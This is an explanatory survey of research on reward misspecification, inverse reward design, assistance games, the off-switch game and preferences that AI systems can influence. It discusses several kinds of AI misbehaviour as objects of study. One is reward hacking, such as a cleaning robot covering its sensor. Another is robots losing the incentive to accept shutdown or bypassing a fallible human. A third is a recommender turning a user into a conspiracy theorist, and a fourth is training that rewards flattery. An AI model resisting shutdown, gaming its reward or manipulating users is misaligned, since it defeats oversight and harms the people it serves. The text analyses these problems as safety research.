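The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment can bring it about, averaged over the environments that the designer considers possible. Write p for the attainability of the most attainable outcome, V for the safety threshold, and b for the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward obtained there. If the agent's expected true reward reaches the threshold, then

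bits in the proxy ≥ D / p

where D = V log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b))

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it compares a coin that succeeds with probability V to one that succeeds with probability b. For a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline b of 0.01, D is 0.5 × 5.64 − 0.5 × 0.99, or about 2.33 bits.

Dividing by p makes the bound large. Telling the agent about one good outcome isn't enough, because that outcome may be impossible. The designer in effect has to provide a list of good outcomes for the agent to work through until it finds one it can attain. If each has a 0.1 chance of being attainable, the agent will go through ten on average, and the designer has to specify them all even though the agent uses only one.

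A toy case shows how the proof works. Each outcome has a 1% chance of being safe. Safe outcomes have a reward of 1, and all others have a reward of 0. Each outcome also gets one of ten labels at random. After the designer has finished, one label is chosen at random, and only outcomes with that label are attainable. Most policies lead to safe outcomes, so a randomly chosen policy does well. But an agent that optimises an unrelated reward ends up with an arbitrary attainable outcome, which has only a 1% chance of being safe.

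A capable agent takes whichever attainable outcome the proxy ranks highest. Since any label could come up, the proxy has to do well in all ten groups, and information about one group is no help with another. The costs therefore add up. D also rises more and more steeply with the success rate, so the cheapest way to average 0.5 is to aim for 0.5 in every group. This takes at least 10 × 2.33 = 23.3 bits. Getting a safe outcome every time would take at least 66. (In this special case, b is just the primordial value, without half the standard deviation.)

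### When is the bound prohibitive?

With a threshold of 0.5, the formula gives these minimum sizes for the proxy's information:

| Attainability of the most attainable outcome | Baseline of 0.01 | Baseline of one in a million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 23 bits | 90 bits |
| one in a million | 0.29 megabytes | 1.1 megabytes |
| one in a billion | 291 megabytes | 1.1 gigabytes |
| one in a trillion | 291 gigabytes | 1.1 terabytes |

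At an attainability of one in a million, the designer needs 2.3 million bits, about as much as the plain text of a short novel. If people supplied the information by choosing between two options, each answer would give at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million answers. A large company could collect that many, but it could hardly collect the 2.3 billion needed at an attainability of one in a billion. The baseline matters much less than attainability, since making it a thousand times smaller adds only about 5 bits to D.

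For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. The terabyte figure doesn't follow from the formula, because D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long one takes to describe. If one record in a million is safe, about twenty bits can pick out a safe one from an agreed list, even if each record fills a terabyte. For D to reach a terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, the baseline would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion.

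The attainability could conceivably be that small, because almost every possible terabyte of data is random noise. But a designer could rule out the noise in one short sentence, which the theorem can't account for because it treats the reward of every outcome as a separate fact. Marklund and colleagues don't estimate the attainability. Their coding agent example illustrates how the requirement could become impossible to meet, but doesn't establish that it would.

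### Preferences with a pattern

Under the theorem's assumptions, the rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution. A robot that learned that a ruined rug is bad could infer nothing about a ruined curtain, or even about the same rug ruined an hour later. Real preferences have patterns, so a short rule can cover any number of outcomes.

Marklund and colleagues call this a limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same reward, and rewards are independent across groups. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable group. They argue that grouping may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. If the outcomes in each group are either all attainable or all unattainable in any given environment, p doesn't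 change.

The opposite extreme gives a much lower bound. Suppose a group contains a million possible recordings of a clean floor, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. There is then a 63% chance that the robot can produce at least one of them, and the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to 3.7 bits. This seems closer to the truth for a cleaning robot, which can get the floor clean in almost any house, even though the exact recording depends on the light and the furniture.

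The theorem also requires that the true reward reveal nothing about which outcomes are attainable. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* casts doubt on this with the example of oxygen, which people want because they evolved on a planet that has it. If people tend to want things their surroundings can supply, the designer's task is easier than the theorem implies.

These simplifications matter for conclusions about civilisation as a whole. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) consider which formal models could test the claim that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an agent pursued it far enough. They identify several conditions that a model must meet to help evaluate arguments for the claim, and each seems to make the model much more complicated. They take no position on whether the claim is true. A model whose outcomes have almost no structure is unlikely to settle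 that question.

### Nearly right

How dangerous a small error is depends on where it occurs, though a lower bound on bits may suggest that every small error is dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes a short proof that if the proxy value of every policy is within ε of its true value, maximising the proxy gives a policy whose true value is at most 2ε below the best. In the worst case, the proxy value is ε too high for the chosen policy and ε too low for the best one. If the cleaning robot's proxy values were never off by more than 0.1, its policy would be at most 0.2 worse than the best.

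Specifying the value of most outcomes correctly may not be enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a railway junction where an agent controls two switches. People value the four settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last makes two trains collide. An agent that agrees about the first three but values the collision at 1 is right about 75% of the settings, but it will cause a crash because it prefers that setting.

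Cross and colleagues consider a test that limits the share of states where an agent disagrees with people. They prove that in a finite world where no state has the perfect value of 1, and people don't value all states equally, this test can rule out every catastrophic agent only by allowing no disagreement at all. A world with twenty switches has about a million states, and a bad value for just one of them can make an agent catastrophic. But they prove only that a catastrophic agent could pass a looser test, not that training is likely to produce one.

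### Rewarding actions

Marklund and colleagues' theorem uses only rewards that depend on outcomes, which they call consequentialist objectives. Deontological objectives instead depend on the actions themselves, as when a developer trains an agent to imitate people. Their model therefore excludes the simplest safe instruction, "do nothing". For the energy grid, that instruction would secure the contemporary value even though it contains no information about anyone's preferences.

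An action-based objective can be short and safe, but it may not be very useful. Outcome-based objectives are attractive because a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, whereas someone who judges each action has to recognise which ones lead towards a cure.

*MONA* (2025) proposes a method between the two. The agent learns to maximise only the immediate reward for each action plus an overseer's estimate of how much that action improves the agent's future prospects. In the case of the robot that opened the front door to let in dust so that it could earn a reward for cleaning, the later reward wouldn't reinforce opening the door, and an overseer who saw no point in opening it wouldn't approve. The agent still acts with foresight, but mostly of a kind that the overseer understands. It could still exploit mistakes in the reward for a single step, which *MONA*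 treats as an easier problem. However, the agent is unlikely to learn a useful strategy if its early steps look pointless to the overseer.

### Optimising a little

A proxy that is disastrous for a perfect optimiser can still help a weaker one. Earlier, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, had given conditions under which optimising an incomplete proxy indefinitely makes true utility arbitrarily low. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that their main condition excludes any true utility with a lowest possible value. (The March theorem avoids this problem, because its rewards never fall below −1.)

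Neth's example has two goods, happiness x and beauty y, and true utility is x + y. Resources limit them to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, neither can fall below 0, and the proxy counts only happiness. Maximising the proxy gives x = 4.25 and y = 0, so true utility is 4.25. This is worse than starting with 3 of each (6) but slightly better than starting with 2 of each (4). Suppose an agent starts with 2 of each and leaves beauty alone for as long as it can. True utility rises from 4 to 6, and it would be much better to stop there, because true utility then falls to 4.25 as the agent gives up beauty for a little more happiness.

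Marklund and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, called Goldilocks' Law. Their limited agent starts by choosing at random among the best uninformed policies. It then shifts towards those with a higher proxy value, but is penalised for moving away from the original mixture. Each policy's probability is therefore proportional to e^(λ × proxy value), where λ is the optimisation pressure. However few bits the designer can convey, some proxy and some λ above 0 let the agent beat the contemporary value. This requires only that some of the uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others.

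The proof uses a proxy made up of a small fraction of the true reward plus random noise. At λ = 0 the agent gets exactly the contemporary value. The noise is as likely to favour a bad policy as a good one, so a slight increase in λ helps on average.

Suppose the cleaning robot has a million ordinary routines that look equally good in advance. In the actual house, half of them work and have a proxy value and a true value of 1, while the rest achieve nothing and have a value of 0 on both measures. The robot also has one trick, covering the sensor, with a proxy value of 10 and a true value of −1.

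| Optimisation pressure λ | Chance of the trick | Expected true value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | one in a million | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.71 |
| 1.5 | 54% | −0.17 |
| 2 | 99% | −0.98 |

A moderate pressure makes the robot more useful, but doubling it is disastrous. Goldilocks' Law guarantees that a good setting exists for some proxy, but it gives no method for finding that setting. A designer who can't measure true reward may not notice when the pressure is too high.

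Developers already penalise a language model for moving too far from its pretrained version and stop training early. Marklund and colleagues recommend both ways of limiting optimisation. Cross and colleagues favour designs such as quantilisers, which choose at random from some top fraction of actions instead of always taking the best. All these methods give up some of what a more capable agent could achieve. Byrnes's objection to correctable rewards also applies to stopping an agent once things get worse because, as Neth notes, the agent might not let people switch it off.

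### Asking later

Marklund and colleagues' other remedy is for the agent to keep learning what the designer wants after it is deployed. The designer can comment on its behavior, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of and look for evidence of people's preferences in its surroundings.

The toy case shows why this could help so much. A designer who doesn't know the environment has to provide information about all ten groups, most of it for situations that never arise. If the agent finds out which label is attainable before it asks, the designer has to provide information about only one group, and the minimum drops from 23.3 bits to 2.33. With a million labels, it would drop from 2.33 million bits to the same 2.33.

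Marklund and colleagues don't prove that learning preferences online prevents catastrophe, and they leave the question of when it might to future work. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show in their model that updating the proxy over time can improve results. But Neth points out that this method requires measuring how much each feature of the world matters at every stage, and people usually resort to proxies because they can't measure that. An agent that learns from people's reactions may also gain from influencing them.

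## Can an agent treat the stated reward as evidence of what was meant?

An agent can start learning what people want before it sees any reactions, because the reward they wrote is evidence. Suppose a designer tests the cleaning robot on bare floors with its usual reward for a clean floor. From this, the robot can learn a good deal about what the designer wants on bare floors but nothing about rugs.

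### Working back from the proxy

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, have the agent work out which true rewards could have led the designer to write this proxy. They assume that the designer chose a proxy that works well in the training environment, though perhaps not the best one. For a candidate true reward w, the assumption is

P(proxy | w) ∝ e^(β × U)

where U is the return, measured by w, that the agent can expect in training if it follows the proxy. The number β describes the designer's skill. At 0 the designer picks proxies at random, and at high values they nearly always pick the best one. The agent then applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the chance that a designer with that true reward would have written this proxy, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

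Suppose the robot trains on a bare floor that starts clean, and the designer could have written only two proxies, a reward of 1 for a clean floor or a reward of 1 for a dirty one. The robot starts by assigning equal probability to three possible true rewards. If the designer wants clean floors, the clean-floor proxy leads the robot to rest, which is worth 10, and the dirty-floor proxy leads it to spill endlessly, which is worth 4.19. With β at 1, the designer writes the clean-floor proxy with probability e^10 / (e^10 + e^4.19), or 0.997.

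| Candidate true reward | Chance of writing the clean-floor proxy | Probability afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| clean floors; rugs don't matter | 0.997 | 0.499 |
| clean floors; a ruined rug costs 20 | 0.997 | 0.499 |
| dirty floors | 0.003 | 0.0015 |

The robot has almost ruled out that the designer wants dirt, but it has learned nothing about rugs, because the two clean-floor candidates are identical for everything that can happen on a bare floor.

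Now the robot moves to a house with a rug and gets the stiff brush from the earlier example, which always cleans the floor but ruins the rug. From a dirty floor, its options have these values:

| Action | If rugs don't matter | If a ruined rug costs 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| brush | 10 | −10 |
| mop | 9.76 | 9.76 |

A robot that took the proxy literally would use the brush. One that averages over the two candidates values the brush at 0 and uses the mop. But averaging amounts to planning with the mean reward, so it gives no extra weight to uncertainty. If the robot had thought it only 1% likely that rugs matter, the brush would have averaged 9.8 and the robot would have used it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more cautious rule, in which the robot draws a sample of candidates from its posterior and picks the plan with the best worst case across that sample. As long as the sample includes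 the candidate that protects rugs, the robot uses the mop.

Under this rule, adding a constant to one candidate's returns can change the robot's choice. Subtracting 100 from every return under "rugs don't matter" does not change how that candidate ranks the options, but the worst cases become −90 for the brush and −90.24 for the mop, so the robot picks the brush. The candidates therefore need a common reference point before the robot can compare them. One option is to give the starting state a value of 0 under every candidate, so that a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. Another is to use the average behaviour from training as the zero point, which did best in the preliminary tests.

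The calculation takes a lot of computation when there are many possible proxies, because the robot has to work out what it would have done in training under each one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either sample some proxies or use a shortcut. In the shortcut, the robot solves the training environment with the proxy, treats the resulting behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times, and applies inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring a reward from behaviour.

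### Lava

The experiments used Lavaland, a grid where a simulated robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, which the proxy reward didn't cover. They measured how often the robot entered a lava cell.

In the easiest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava, but the lava indicator was never on in training. Any weight on it would have produced the same training behaviour, so the robot did not rely on the weight the proxy gave it. In a version meant to produce reward hacking, two sensors always agreed in training, but in the test one classified lava as grass and the other classified it as the target. The cautious robot went to the cell that both sensors classified as the target. In both versions, robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less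 often than robots that took the proxy literally.

The harder versions had no lava indicator. Each cell produced 50 numbers, drawn from a distribution that depended on the cell's terrain. When the designer fitted a proxy directly to these numbers, the results were similar to those in the easy versions. When the designer first trained a classifier to sort cells into dirt, grass and target, every method did much worse, partly because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

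Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the cautious robot avoids anything unfamiliar, including "a giant pot of gold". They expect the posterior to be more useful for deciding what to ask the designer.

### Asking the designer again

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) explains why one proxy gives so little information. In its example, Alice is training an assistant to buy plane tickets. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. Her first reward counts only the price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight. After she adds a penalty for layovers, it picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, so she stops there. But she has forgotten to penalize overnight flights, and the assistant later buys one because it is cheaper.

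Her final reward shows only which flight she likes best. The active version therefore asks her to choose between two rewards that are both wrong because they ignore layovers. With one, the assistant would buy an $8 daytime flight, and with the other, the $6 overnight flight. When she picks the first, the assistant learns that she dislikes flying overnight more than the extra cost. The program chooses each question to maximize the expected information about the true reward. It can also fix most of the weights and ask her to set just one.

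In simulations with a million possible true rewards, well-chosen questions led to better behaviour in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. In a smaller test, even random questions with few options did better after about five answers. A formula generated all the answers, so these results don't show how well people can choose between rewards. The questions also concern behaviour in the training environment, so if it contains no rug, the robot can't learn from Alice's answers what a rug is worth.

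The designer could add training environments with rugs, but a single reward that works in all of them is hard to write, since fixing the behaviour in one often breaks it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each environment. The robot treats each one as evidence about the same true reward and multiplies the likelihoods:

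P(w | all proxies) ∝ P(w) × P(proxy 1 | w, environment 1) × P(proxy 2 | w, environment 2) × …

They tested this with 30 people who set rewards for a grid environment and 60 who set them for a simulated robot arm that had to avoid a person and a vase. Across the two studies, writing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time on average than writing one reward for all of them. In environments participants hadn't seen, it also led to 69.8% less regret, which is the true return lost compared with the best behaviour.

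In further tests on the grid, designing separate rewards had an advantage when each environment contained three or four of the five terrains. It had no advantage with two terrains, because both methods were easy, or with all five, because participants had to set every weight each time. With three, seven or nine environments instead of five, regret was still lower, but the saving in time was no longer statistically significant. All participants saw the behaviour they were supposed to produce, which real designers have to work out for themselves.

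### A game with one informed player

In an assistance game, the person acts alongside the robot, rather than only writing a reward beforehand as in inverse reward design. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines an assistance game as an MDP with two players, a person and a robot. The reward depends on the state, both players' actions and a parameter θ, which only the person knows. Both players receive the same reward and know the prior distribution over θ. The robot therefore has a fixed aim, to maximise the person's reward, but it has to learn what that reward is from the person's behaviour.

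In their example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot starts out thinking every value equally likely. A person who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would infer that θ is above 0.5 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, and the robot takes this as a sign that they hardly care which they get, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's own items are then worth 0.04 less, but the robot's are worth 3.2 more.

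Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning doesn't capture this because it assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them. In an assistance game, teaching and asking questions help the person and the agent earn their shared reward, so nobody has to reward these behaviors separately.

Such games are hard to solve because the robot has to plan over its own possible beliefs. *The Oversight Game* (2025) credits AssistanceZero, also from 2025, with the first scalable method. AssistanceZero helped a player build in Minecraft when the player could have had any of more than 10^400 goals. Recent formulations such as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still assume that both players know the prior. They also usually keep θ constant, so they don't cover people who change their minds.

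### Would the robot let itself be switched off?

A robot with a fixed reward normally has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it can't earn any reward afterwards. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue that uncertainty about the reward can remove this reason. Their robot is considering an action. It can act at once without consulting the person, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

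Suppose the action is using the brush, which is worth 10 if rugs don't matter and −10 if they do. Switching off is worth 0. The person knows whether rugs matter.

| Robot's confidence that the brush is fine | Act at once | Ask a person who is always right | Ask a person who is right 90% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

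If the robot is 80% confident that the action is good, asking a person who is always right is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because that person stops the robot in every bad case. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore gains 2 by leaving the switch alone and letting the person use it when the brush would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

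The main objection also appears in the table, where the gain from asking falls to 0.1 when the robot is 99% confident and disappears at 100%. If the person is right only 90% of the time, a robot that is 99% sure loses 0.9 by asking, so it should bypass them. When the stakes are equal on both sides, as here, asking helps only if the person's reliability exceeds the robot's confidence.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the calculation to any belief the robot holds and any error rates for the person. The value of asking is the expected gain from good actions the person allows, minus the expected loss from bad actions the person wrongly allows. Higher stakes can restore the robot's incentive to ask. If using the brush on an irreplaceable rug were worth −1,000, a robot that was 99% sure the brush was fine would value acting at −0.1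 and asking the less reliable person at 7.9.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot creates the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, so a designer can't solve the problem by making it as unsure as possible. Extra uncertainty reduces that value more when the robot has more actions to choose from. They also note that the switch is the only source of information in their game. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide whether to go ahead.

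Researchers disagree about whether a confident robot is at fault when it stops deferring. In some cases it clearly isn't, such as when a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool doesn't offer the toddler an off switch. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Milli and colleagues on the more general point that when people make mistakes, a robot that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that obeys literally. But this holds only if the robot has a good model of those preferences, and people want an off switch mainly for cases where the model is poor.

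*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs cases of this kind, where a programmer's error in the set of possible rewards removes the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. If the programmer leaves out every reward in which rugs matter, the robot starts in the bottom row of the table. When the person presses the switch, the robot can only conclude that the person has made a mistake. Carey would rather have shutdown depend on something smaller, such as one verified module, than on a correct prior over everything people might want. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also avoids relying on uncertainty. It gives the robot several separate rewards in a strict order of priority, including one for keeping the switch usable. The paper also proves that a robot that accepts correction needn't be beneficial overall, and that a robot can be beneficial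 overall without accepting correction.

### Several kinds of feedback

Recent methods combine more sources of evidence. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) infers one reward from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops. Each type of evidence has its own likelihood, and the method multiplies these likelihoods, as Ratner and colleagues do with proxies. For stops, the model assumes that a person becomes more likely to intervene as the agent's mistakes accumulate. A neural network approximates the posterior, so the method doesn't need to solve a new planning problem for every candidate reward.

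The table shows the true returns of agents trained on the inferred rewards in three of the six environments. A score of 100 matches an agent trained on the true reward, and 0 matches random behaviour.

| Environment | Comparisons only | Demonstrations only | Ratings only | All four types |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 100.0 |
| grid with a trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 95.3 |
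| landing a spacecraft | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 93.5 |

The agents with all four types of feedback also had more feedback in total. When Baur and colleagues held the total constant, a single informative type often did better on the grids than a mixture of several. Mixing has a clearer benefit when one source is unreliable. On the cliff grid, corrupting the ratings, the comparisons or the stops reduced the combined method's score from 100 to no lower than 90, but corrupting the demonstrations reduced it to 38. A program simulated all the feedback, and the researchers chose the kinds of errors it made.

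### Discounting uncertain rewards

Developers of language models face the same choice between averaging and caution when several reward models disagree about a response. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the common rules from one formula for an adjusted reward:

adjusted reward = −c × log( average of e^(−r/c) )

The average is over the possible rewards r, and a smaller c means more caution. If the brush is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, the adjusted reward is close to the mean of 0 when c is very large, −4.3 when c is 10, and close to the worst case of −10 when c is very small. Adjusting c therefore moves the rule between plain averaging and the worst-case rule from Lavaland.

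*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that caution helps when a program picks the best of several outputs, though in a setting that the paper itself calls unrealistic. But *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that one form of caution, keeping a reasoning model close to its starting behaviour while it trains on fixed data, can make the model hack its reward more when it later trains on its own outputs.

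*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes an agent that divides an action's estimated value by 1 plus a penalty, which combines disagreement among the agent's own value estimates with disagreement among the people who rate its actions. On a grid with traps that paid a high proxy reward, this agent entered the traps 274 times in its last 100 episodes, 93.6% fewer than the roughly 4,290 times for a standard deep Q-network.

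This evidence is weaker than it looks because Singha's simulation built in the method's assumption that people and models disagree most where the reward is most wrong. Singha programmed one of the three simulated raters to give erratic rewards in the traps. If none of the three had accounted for rugs, they would have agreed, and the brush would have kept its full value. The division also raises the score of a harmful action when its value is uncertain. An uncertain action with an estimated value of −10 and a penalty of 1 scores −5, so it ranks above an action with a certain value of −6.

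### Rewards outside the list

These methods can choose only among the rewards that somebody has included in the prior. Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's prior probability by a likelihood, so a candidate that starts at 0 stays at 0 whatever the evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that inverse reward design can't be expected to work unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward.

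The posterior can become narrow even when the true reward isn't among the candidates. In one of Mindermann and colleagues' tests, the true reward depended on combinations of features, but the candidates included only rewards that added up features separately. The posterior still narrowed, and the program then performed badly in new environments.

The robots avoided lava without a lava indicator because lava produced unusual readings among the 50 numbers, and some of the candidate rewards happened to penalise those readings. So a designer needn't name a hazard if the sensors can distinguish it and the set of candidate rewards includes some that penalise it. If lava had produced the same readings as dirt, every candidate reward would have given the two the same value.

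An assistance game also fixes the form of the reward. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that the game assumes a person has a utility function and leaves open only which one it is. This matters if some goods can't be compared. The definition of the game also includes a complete set of states, a set of actions for each player and a set of possible values of θ. This is the known-domain assumption again, so a robot that is unaware of rugs has no reason to ask about them.

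## What if the people whose preferences count change their minds?

Assistance games usually treat the person's preferences as constant, but preferences can change. An owner who cares about rugs this year may not care next year, perhaps because the cleaning robot has ruined them all and the owner has got used to bare floors. In that case, the robot has two sets of preferences to satisfy, the owner's earlier ones and the later ones that its own behaviour helped to produce.

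### Putting the person into the problem

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe such cases with a dynamic-reward MDP, or DR-MDP. It has states and actions like any MDP, but it also has a set of "cognitive states", written θ. A cognitive state covers anything that affects how the person evaluates events, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the transition probabilities take the form

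P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

so an action can change the person as well as the world. The same step can now have several scores, one for each state of mind that might judge it.

A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximizes the expected undiscounted sum of R_θ over a fixed number of steps. A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ that the person could reach. If all the possible versions of the person would choose the same policy, changes of mind don't affect which policy to choose.

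Carroll and colleagues argue that adding θ to the state to recover an ordinary MDP leaves open the main question of which preferences should be used to score each step. If an action makes an owner who loves rugs stop loving them, the enlarged state records both preferences but doesn't determine which one should be used to score that step. A designer could score every step by the person's preferences at the time, but that would be a choice about whose judgement counts.

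If a fixed reward can depend on the whole history, it can express whichever rule the designer chooses for handling changes of mind. The designer still has to decide which of a person's judgements the reward should represent.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them puts Bob in an "influenced" state of mind for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his "natural" one. His rewards are:

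| Bob's state of mind | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| natural | 10 | −100 |
| influenced | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob doesn't want to see this material even if he comes to believe it. Influenced Bob wants to see it even if he stops believing it. No policy is best for both, so the problem is normatively ambiguous. If Bob starts in his natural state, ten steps give these totals:

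| Who scores the steps | Never show | Always show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| natural Bob | 100 | −1,000 |
| influenced Bob | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 100 | 800 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 | 1,000 |

Scoring each step by Bob's preferences at that step makes it optimal to turn him into a conspiracy theorist, even though the rule sounds respectful. The system loses 100 on the first step, which is scored by his original preferences, and gains 100 on each of the other nine, which are scored by his new ones.

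Scoring by Bob's initial preferences avoids this if he starts in his natural state. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy is to keep him one. If he drifted back to his natural state, the system would influence him again, against his wishes at that point. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Learning his preferences again at regular intervals may not help, because a locked-in Bob would ask for more of the same.

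If becoming a conspiracy theorist is much worse than −100 suggests, natural Bob should give it a lower score, but even at −1,000, influencing him gives the higher total score from the thirteenth step on. Natural Bob could keep lowering his score as the number of steps grows, but influenced Bob could raise his own in reply, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this could go on forever. Adding up the scores also assumes that 100 points mean the same to both Bobs, which philosophers dispute.

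One could also object that only Bob's beliefs have changed, since he wanted the truth all along. Carroll and colleagues agree that it seems strange to treat a change of belief as a change of reward. But in practice, methods that learn rewards from people's behaviour pick up beliefs, moods and biases along with preferences. A designer who managed to separate them could score every step as Bob would if he knew the facts. That would probably protect Bob, but it wouldn't help with somebody whose values had changed.

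### Eight standards

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose judgement counts. The third column of the table assumes that Bob starts in his natural state and that the system plans at least three steps ahead, except under the myopic standard.

| Standard | Whose judgement counts | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| real-time reward | the person at each step | influenced | rewards making people easier to please |
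| final reward | the person at the end | influenced | ignores all earlier objections |
| initial reward | the person at the start | left alone | can lock in a bad start |
| natural-shifts reward | the person as they would have been without the system | left alone | can't aim for anything better than that |
| constrained real-time reward | the person at each step, but the system mustn't alter how they change | left alone | rules out helpful influence too |
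| myopic reward | the person now, looking one step ahead | left alone | allows influence that pays at once |
| privileged reward | one chosen state of mind | depends on the choice | somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | every state of mind the person could reach | left alone | may allow only inaction |

ParetoUD, the most cautious standard, first rules out any policy that some version of the person would think worse than doing nothing. Among the rest, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. The robot can still act under this standard. Suppose its owner sometimes cares about rugs and sometimes doesn't, and the robot can use the mop, use the stiff brush or leave the floor dirty. Both versions of the owner prefer mopping to a dirty floor, but the one who cares about rugs would rather have a dirty floor than a ruined rug. That rules out the brush,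 so the robot mops. Bob's two versions disagree so completely that only doing nothing meets the standard.

Under some simplifying assumptions, current methods resemble several of these standards. A recommender trained on clicks uses the person's judgement at the time of each click, which is real-time reward. Training language models on people's comparisons of finished responses is closer to final reward, which creates an incentive to win people over by flattering them or hiding information. A developer who trains a reward model and then uses it to train an agent for long conversations is using something like initial reward.

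An agent that optimizes initial reward may still change the initial preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An agent that follows this ambition encourages him to become one. He then hates it and would score every further step at −10, but the agent keeps encouraging him because it still scores each step by his earlier preferences.

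Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight standards either permit undesirable influence or are too cautious. They show this with very small examples, which prove that each standard can fail but not that it would fail in a particular product. A second story, with exactly the same numbers as Bob's, provides a more general argument. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but when she is energised she is glad of them and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.

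Many people would leave Bob alone but nudge Diana. No rule based only on the rewards and transitions can do both, because these are identical in the two cases. A fuller description might distinguish the cases, for example by recording that Bob's new state of mind depends on falsehoods. Carroll and colleagues accept this, but doubt that designers could record every such fact for a system that deals with many people and subjects.

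### How far ahead the system plans

With Bob's current preferences as the standard, a system that plans two steps ahead leaves him alone, because influencing him totals 0 and doing nothing totals 20. At three steps, influence wins by 100 to 30. This suggests keeping the planning horizon short, and some researchers have recommended that. Others have recommended the opposite. Carroll and colleagues reconcile them by identifying three effects of a longer horizon:

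- It makes slower kinds of influence possible.
- It leaves more time for influence to repay its initial cost.
- It can reveal long-term harm that a shorter horizon hides.

A clickbait headline gets a click now but makes users trust the recommendations less. A system that optimizes only one step ahead will therefore use clickbait, while one with a longer horizon may not. YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon could also let a recommender learn to make its users addicted, which increases reward only after many steps.

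In one of the paper's constructed examples, influence is impossible with a horizon of one step and possible but not optimal from two to five. It is optimal from six to fifteen, but not from sixteen on, because each further step under the new preferences yields less reward than the one before. A designer who tested only horizons of five and twenty would miss the problem.

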